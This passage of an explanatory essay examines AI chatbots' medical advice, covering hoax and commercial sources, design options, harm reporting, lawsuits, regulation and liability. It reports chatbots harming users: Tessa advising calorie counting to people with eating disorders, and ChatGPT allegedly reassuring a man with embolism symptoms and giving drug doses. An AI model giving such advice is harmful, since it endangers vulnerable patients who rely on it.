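People made the same mistake. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints in a paper in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. A vetted library would keep such a paper out only if somebody read it before adding it. An automatic rule that admits anything with an abstract and a reference list would let it in.

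Bixonimania was a hoax, and no one knows how many patients heard that they might have it. Commercial websites are a better guide to the everyday effects of unvetted sources.

### Clinics as sources

Many clinics sell stem-cell treatments for conditions they have not been shown to help. In November 2026, Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) reported on a study led by health researcher Jeremy Snyder and published in *Connections Digital Health & AI*, a BMJ journal. In tests run from five cities in North America and Europe, his team asked six chatbots "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and similar questions about autism and cerebral palsy.

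The 540 queries produced 5,025 links to sources. Of these, 23.4%, or nearly 1,200, led to businesses that sell treatments, while only 3.7% led to government and other public bodies. Research institutions accounted for 49.1%. The share of links to sellers varied enormously between chatbots:

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
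| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

A chatbot might cite a clinic to warn about it, so a link to the clinic does not prove that the answer repeated the clinic's claims. But a worried parent who clicks the link arrives at a sales page. The wide range also suggests that companies can do a lot about the problem by changing how they search for and select sources.

About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that has nothing to do with stem cells. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells to attract searches. The chatbot gives the parent a single, calmly worded answer based on pages that a search engine would have listed as competing websites.

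*Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (2024) criticized Google's AI summaries for relying on clinics that sell unproven treatments, and said its ordinary search results had done the same for years before that.

### What happened to Tessa

Letting a chatbot use only sentences that experts have written looks like the safest alternative. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, had such a chatbot, called Tessa. Researchers led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft had written it as a short programme to improve body image and prevent eating disorders. Tessa followed fixed rules and could reply only with text from its script.

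In a randomised trial published in 2022, the researchers tested this version with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. After three and six months, women who had used it were slightly less worried about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list. But because the replies were fixed, some users who wrote something distressing got a cheerful stock response that did not fit.

Cass, the company that ran Tessa, later added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could produce sentences that no expert had seen. Cass said its contract with the charity covered this upgrade, but the charity said it had never been told and would not have agreed.

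In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, published screenshots in which Tessa advised her to count calories and weigh herself regularly. *AI Turns Deadly*, a short article on dangerous chatbot answers, mentions users' reports that Tessa told someone with anorexia to keep losing weight. The charity withdrew Tessa within days because of the harmful advice, while it was preparing to close its staffed helpline.

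The trial tested the scripted version, a different system with the same name, so it did not show that this system was safe. Much of the advice might also have passed a check against a reputable library, since doctors recommend counting calories to some patients who need to lose weight. The advice was dangerous here because of who was likely to be asking, and a passage about dieting does not include that information.

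### Scripts, retrieval or rules?

A third design stores medical knowledge as rules instead of prose. The rules rely on an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field and how they relate. It might record that rivaroxaban is a blood thinner and that ibuprofen belongs to a family of anti-inflammatory painkillers. One rule can then warn against combining any member of that family with any blood thinner. When a new blood thinner comes on the market, an editor adds it to that category and the warning applies at once.

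*Decision Support Based on Large Language Models* (Smirnov, Levashova and Ponomarev) proposes a design that combines an ontology with a language model and separate problem-solving software. In one system the paper reviews, for scheduling meetings, the model turns people's messages into precise constraints, such as "not before ten on Tuesday". A conventional program then finds a time that satisfies all of them or reports that none exists, and the model explains the result in ordinary language. In medicine, the model would translate the patient's message, but a rule-based program would decide whether a drug was safe.

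| | Expert-written script | Retrieval-augmented generation | Rules or ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only questions the writers expected | Anything in the documents, and often beyond them, because the model fills gaps | Only concepts and rules that someone has entered |
| Upkeep | Experts rewrite every affected reply | Staff replace documents and remove old ones | Specialists change one rule and check its effect on others |
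| Predictability | High, and testers can read every reply | Low, since wording and sometimes content vary | High once the facts are in, but the model may enter the wrong facts |

Rules suit questions with a limited number of possible answers, such as whether two drugs interact. They handle unexpected cases badly, as MYCIN did with cholera. They also become much less reliable if nobody supervises what is added to them. One system that Smirnov and colleagues review fills gaps in its medical knowledge by searching outside documents and adding what it finds. Unless an expert approves each addition, something like bixonimania could end up in the rules.

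The paper describes an architecture and does not report a clinical trial, so it cannot show that patients would get safer advice. A sensible clinic might use all three designs, with rules for drug interactions, fixed wording for emergencies and retrieval for general questions about back pain. It would then need to decide which design should handle each message, and a mistake could send an emergency to the wrong one.

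### Facts about ibuprofen, but not about the patient

Suppose the maternity clinic has removed its old leaflets and fixed its search, and the patient types only, "My back hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?" Her message doesn't mention that she is pregnant, so the model answers without that fact. The software is also unlikely to retrieve the warning about week 20, because it searches for what she wrote.

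A rough calculation shows how much this limits the benefit of a better library. Let f be the chance that the system finds and correctly uses the general medical facts, and c the chance that it has the deciding fact about the patient. If a good answer needs both, and the two are independent, its probability is

f × c.

Suppose vetting raises f from 0.80 to 0.98, but only half of patients mention the deciding fact (c = 0.50). The share of good answers rises from 40% to 49%. If the clinic had instead kept its old library and got the deciding fact from 90% of patients, the share would have been 72%. These numbers are invented, but 0.50 is a plausible value for c, given how often people in the Oxford trial left out details.

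A vetted knowledge base could help make the advice safer if its editors stored questions as well as answers. The entry on ibuprofen could include questions about pregnancy, kidney disease and blood thinners, and the software could wait for an answer to each before making a recommendation. Smirnov and colleagues describe a similar surgical system, which searches the patient's record for missing tests and abnormal results before it drafts a recommendation from national guidelines.

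That works in a hospital, where staff can order the missing test. At home, the system has to ask the patient, who may not know the answer.

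## Who notices bad advice, and who answers for it?

*Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when one of its researchers had gallstones and emergency room staff told him to "watch his diet". He searched Google for a gallstone diet and got an AI-generated summary of a diet that would supposedly get rid of the stones. The summary cited a Mayo Clinic article, which had actually called the remedy ineffective and risky. If he had tried the diet and got worse, his doctors would have seen a patient with painful gallstones, which are common even without bad advice.

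### Why bad advice leaves so little trace

Other people can learn that a chatbot's advice hurt someone only if the patient suspects the advice, mentions it to a clinician and shows what the chatbot wrote, and the clinician has somewhere to report it. If each of these four conditions were met 30% of the time, a figure made up for illustration, fewer than one case in a hundred would reach someone who could spot a pattern. The man with bromide poisoning did not at first mention what he had been taking or why.

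Kai-Cheng Yang of Binghamton University and colleagues examine this problem in *The invisible risks of AI-generated health information* (*Nature Health*, October 2026), using the bromide case as their example. The conversation stayed on the company's platform, so the doctors could not see what ChatGPT had told their patient, Digital Trends reported. The patient could not recover it himself, according to *Учени сигнализират*, a Bulgarian news report on the paper by 24 Chasa.

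Many such records exist. ChatGPT normally keeps past conversations in the user's account and allows them to be downloaded, and people who have sued OpenAI quote theirs at length. However, doctors routinely ask patients about supplements but not about chatbots.

An AI summary above search results is harder to recover, because the same search may produce different text the next day. *Invisible prescribers* (van Kolfschooten and Gross, 2025) gives "Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets?" as an example of a question that Google now answers this way. On the social network X, the chatbot Grok replies to users in public, so other people read its health claims without having asked anything and have no conversation to show a doctor.

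Outside researchers can't easily check models for bad advice. Companies restrict large-scale testing through their terms of service and bot detection, and they change models without giving version numbers that researchers can trace.

Errors come to light more easily when people can challenge them. DeVerna and colleagues cite a report on private American insurers that used algorithms to refuse care after hospital stays. The insurers reversed more than 90% of the refusals that were appealed. That figure exists only because people could appeal. It probably overstates the overall error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

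### What Yang and colleagues propose

Independent en Español's *Revelan la aterradora razón por la que pedir consejos de salud* sets out their main proposals. Companies should let users access their health conversations to share with clinicians, and should build better ways to identify, report and investigate harmful advice. Legislators should make companies liable for their chatbots' advice, as doctors are for malpractice. Yang also wants independent monitoring, because he does not expect companies to do all this voluntarily when it conflicts with their incentive to make money.

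Access to conversations is easiest to achieve because much of it already exists. Conversation records would be more useful to investigators if they also included the model version and any documents the system had searched.

24 Chasa reports a further proposal that social networks label AI-generated health content and withhold it until competent medical authorities approve it. Labels are feasible, but approval in advance probably isn't. DeVerna and colleagues, who include Yang, themselves point out that health agencies cannot check millions of variations.

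### Could it work like drug safety reporting?

In 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for reporting suspected drug reactions. In the United States, doctors and patients can report to the FDA, and manufacturers must pass on serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days. A report needs only an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction, without proof that the drug was the cause.

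Regulators then look for reactions that come up unusually often with one drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio,

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)],

where a is the number of reports about the drug that mention the reaction and b the number that don't, while c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. The measure could work for chatbots too. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot involved delayed emergency care, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports about the others. The ratio would be 4, a good reason to investigate, and nobody would need to know how many people use each product. It would not prove that the chatbot was worse, because one widely reported lawsuit can prompt a rush of similar complaints.

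Voluntary reporting also misses most cases. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported.

Harm is harder to trace to advice than to a drug. A tablet has a fixed composition, and a doctor can often stop the drug and see whether the reaction goes away. A chatbot's answer depends on the user's wording, the earlier conversation and the model version, and the user then decides what to do. But investigators can judge whether an answer was unsafe, given what the user had typed, even if they cannot prove that it caused an injury. Aviation authorities similarly collect reports of near misses, even though no one was hurt.

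A full report could also expose far more than a drug report, since a conversation about insomnia may mention an affair or a relative's illness. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, does not apply to consumer AI products, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health, Which Ingests Your Entire Medical Records*. DeVerna and colleagues warn that leaked health data can lead to insurance discrimination and blackmail. Users could submit only the question and answer at issue, but then an investigator might not see that they had mentioned a pregnancy ten messages earlier.

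Investigating reports would cost a lot. OpenAI said in January 2026 that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. If one in 10,000 of them filed a report each week, that would make about 1.2 million reports a year, more than half of the roughly two million the FDA receives about drugs. Software could sort them, but clinicians would still have to read the serious ones.

### Lawsuits over advice

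CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him instructions on doses and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. The lawsuit cites California's ban on practising medicine without a licence. The CBS report of 16 October included no reply from OpenAI. No ruling had been reported by December 2026, so his claims remain allegations.

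Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued in July 2026. Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026) reports his claim that GPT-4o told him to stay at home and limit his movement when he had dizzy spells. When he mentioned groin tenderness, a possible sign of a blood clot, it allegedly replied that this was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, which nearly killed him. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* lists eight legal claims in his suit, including defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorised practice of medicine.

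OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. It added that attributing people's medical decisions entirely to chatbots oversimplifies the problem and could limit access to useful tools. Winters also wants a court to make ChatGPT end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help. That could backfire unless ChatGPT first tells the user to call an ambulance.

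In May 2026, the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's advice about drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that their complaint treats the chatbot's dose recommendations as practicing medicine without a license.

Bad advice can also harm someone other than the user. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 because a woman had used ChatGPT to challenge her settlement with the insurer. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports the insurer's claim that she then filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help. The insurer alleges unlicensed practice of law and, according to the National Law Review, abuse of process.

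Older cases about books suggest how courts might approach such claims. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they picked relying on an encyclopedia. The judges held that the information in a book is not a product, so product liability did not apply. They distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might be one too. A chatbot's answer reads like a page from a book, but the software writes it in response to one person's symptoms, which makes it harder to defend as general information.

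### What state laws cover

American states have mostly relied on their power to license professionals. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of the year, 29 of which became law in 20 states. Seven states set rules for consumer chatbots.

Utah and Nevada passed laws on AI in mental health care in the spring of 2025, and Illinois followed in August. Under the main provision of Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them (DLA Piper, 2025). Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, according to Quartz (2026), but the law exempts pastoral counselling, peer support and apps sold only as self-help.

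*States crack down on AI for behavioral health care* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025), *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (MultiState) and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describe laws in other states. The table's last column follows from what each law targets.

| State | What the law restricts | What it leaves out |
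|---|---|---|
| Nevada | AI systems that companies offer as mental health care, with penalties of $15,000 | General chatbots that companies do not offer as care |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots that do not make the required disclosures | Poor advice from a chatbot that makes them |
| Tennessee, Idaho | Chatbots that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals | Bad advice from a chatbot that admits to being software |
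| Colorado, Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional | Advice on physical illness |

Whether these laws apply depends heavily on how a company describes its product. A woman who asks ChatGPT whether to confront her boyfriend may get advice that a therapist would never give, but the laws would not cover it because she did not ask for therapy and OpenAI did not offer it. They would not cover Winters' embolism either. Fines punish the company without compensating the person it harmed.

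New York's Senate Bill S7263 would let users sue for damages when a chatbot impersonates a licensed professional. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, the bill's sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), argues that chatbots should meet the same standard as a person, who would face criminal charges for posing as a doctor and making someone ill. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill's wording covers much more than impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The bill had not become law when it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

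### What European law adds

BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act requires risk management for high-risk and general-purpose AI, but questions whether this will make a tangible difference. The high-risk category includes systems for triaging emergency patients and AI in many medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

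Other parts of the Act already apply. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including deaths and serious harm to health. That is close to the reporting duty Yang and colleagues want, but a company can report only the incidents it learns about.

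Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device in Europe depends largely on the purpose its maker states. A disclaimer such as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" therefore warns users and can also help keep the product outside the stricter rules for medical devices.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

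The directive does not treat information itself as a product, so it may not cover advice. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a chatbot's wrong answer is more like that column or a faulty medical device.

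### What developers tell users not to do

OpenAI's usage policy forbids customers from using its services for personalised advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. The Tab's *Wait, is ChatGPT really banning health advice?* (2025) quotes this clause and claims that ChatGPT would now explain only general principles. OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, said at the time that the model's behaviour had not changed, and about ten weeks later the company launched ChatGPT Health. The clause restricts how customers may use the service but doesn't stop the model from answering.

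Anthropic's policy of September 2025 sets requirements for businesses whose consumer products use Claude to give medical or legal guidance. A qualified professional must review the guidance before it reaches the consumer, and the business must disclose its use of AI. These requirements do not protect someone who asks Claude directly. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits automated decisions made without human supervision that harm people's rights in fields such as health care and law, but it barely addresses a person who asks for advice and then decides alone.

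### Do disclaimers help?

Models now give fewer warnings. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sonali Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in just under 1% in 2025. Winters alleges that in his own conversations, early advice to see a professional eventually stopped. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that Google's health summaries showed a warning only after readers clicked for more text.

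Restoring the old disclaimers might change little. DeVerna and colleagues cite a survey in which 67.9% of ChatGPT users were sceptical of its health information, yet 31% had changed their medications because of it. Another 35.6% had sought a referral, which is often sensible. CTV News' *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* reports a survey in which only 27% trusted AI to give accurate health information, but about half used it. People who followed its advice were five times more likely to report a bad effect on their health. Sicker people may both seek more advice and have more health problems, so the survey cannot show that the advice caused the harm.

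A warning on every answer also doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of answers are unsafe. If every answer carries a warning, an answer with a warning still has only a 5% chance of being unsafe. If a company instead put warnings on 10% of answers and those included four-fifths of the unsafe ones, the chance would be 40%, and users would have good reason to check. This would be hard to achieve because models are poor at recognising their own errors. But in Observer's *What Doctors Really Think of ChatGPT Health and A.I. Medical Advice* (2026), Saurabh Gombar, a Stanford clinician and executive of an AI company, similarly wants companies to flag answers that have little evidence behind them.

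The Observer article also notes that disclaimers serve to prevent legal recourse, whereas patients can sue a doctor for malpractice. The courts must still decide whether a disclaimer defeats claims like Winters'.

### Would liability take useful advice away?

OpenAI's argument about access is a serious one, since KFF's poll showed that many poorer people ask AI because of the cost of care. The kind of liability matters a great deal. A doctor is liable for malpractice only if the care fell below the standard of a competent colleague and caused harm. Under the broadest form of strict liability, a company would pay for every injury its advice caused, even if it had been careful.

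Suppose a thousand health answers bring users $1,000 of benefit, cause $300 of harm and earn the company $100. Reasonable precautions would cost $50 and prevent $200 of the harm. Under a malpractice standard, the company takes the precautions and keeps $50. Under strict liability, it must also pay for the remaining $100 of harm, so it loses $50 and has reason to withdraw the service. Strict liability can therefore end a service that does more good than harm, though a real company might be able to raise its prices or buy insurance instead.

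A company might instead keep the service and make it more cautious. It could be sued over a missed emergency, but rarely over a needless trip to hospital, so it would have reason to weigh missed emergencies far more heavily than needless trips. The service would then send almost everyone to a doctor, which is least useful to someone who lives four hours away.

Vaccines offer a precedent. After a wave of lawsuits in the 1980s, several American manufacturers stopped making them. In 1986 Congress created a compensation programme, now funded by a small tax on each dose, which pays for recognised injuries without proof of fault. A similar fund for chatbot advice would preserve access to it, but officials would have to decide which injuries the advice caused. This is much easier with vaccines, because officials can use a list of known reactions and the date of the injection.

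The harm from withdrawing chatbots may also be smaller than their makers suggest. In the Oxford trial, people with a chatbot did no better than people using their normal resources, though those resources included the NHS website. DeVerna and colleagues add that people with the least access to care are the most exposed to a chatbot's mistakes, and that a cheap substitute may weaken the incentive to provide them with human care. These people are unlikely to find a lawyer unless the injury is severe and a record of the conversation survives, so a place to report bad advice could help them more than the right to sue.
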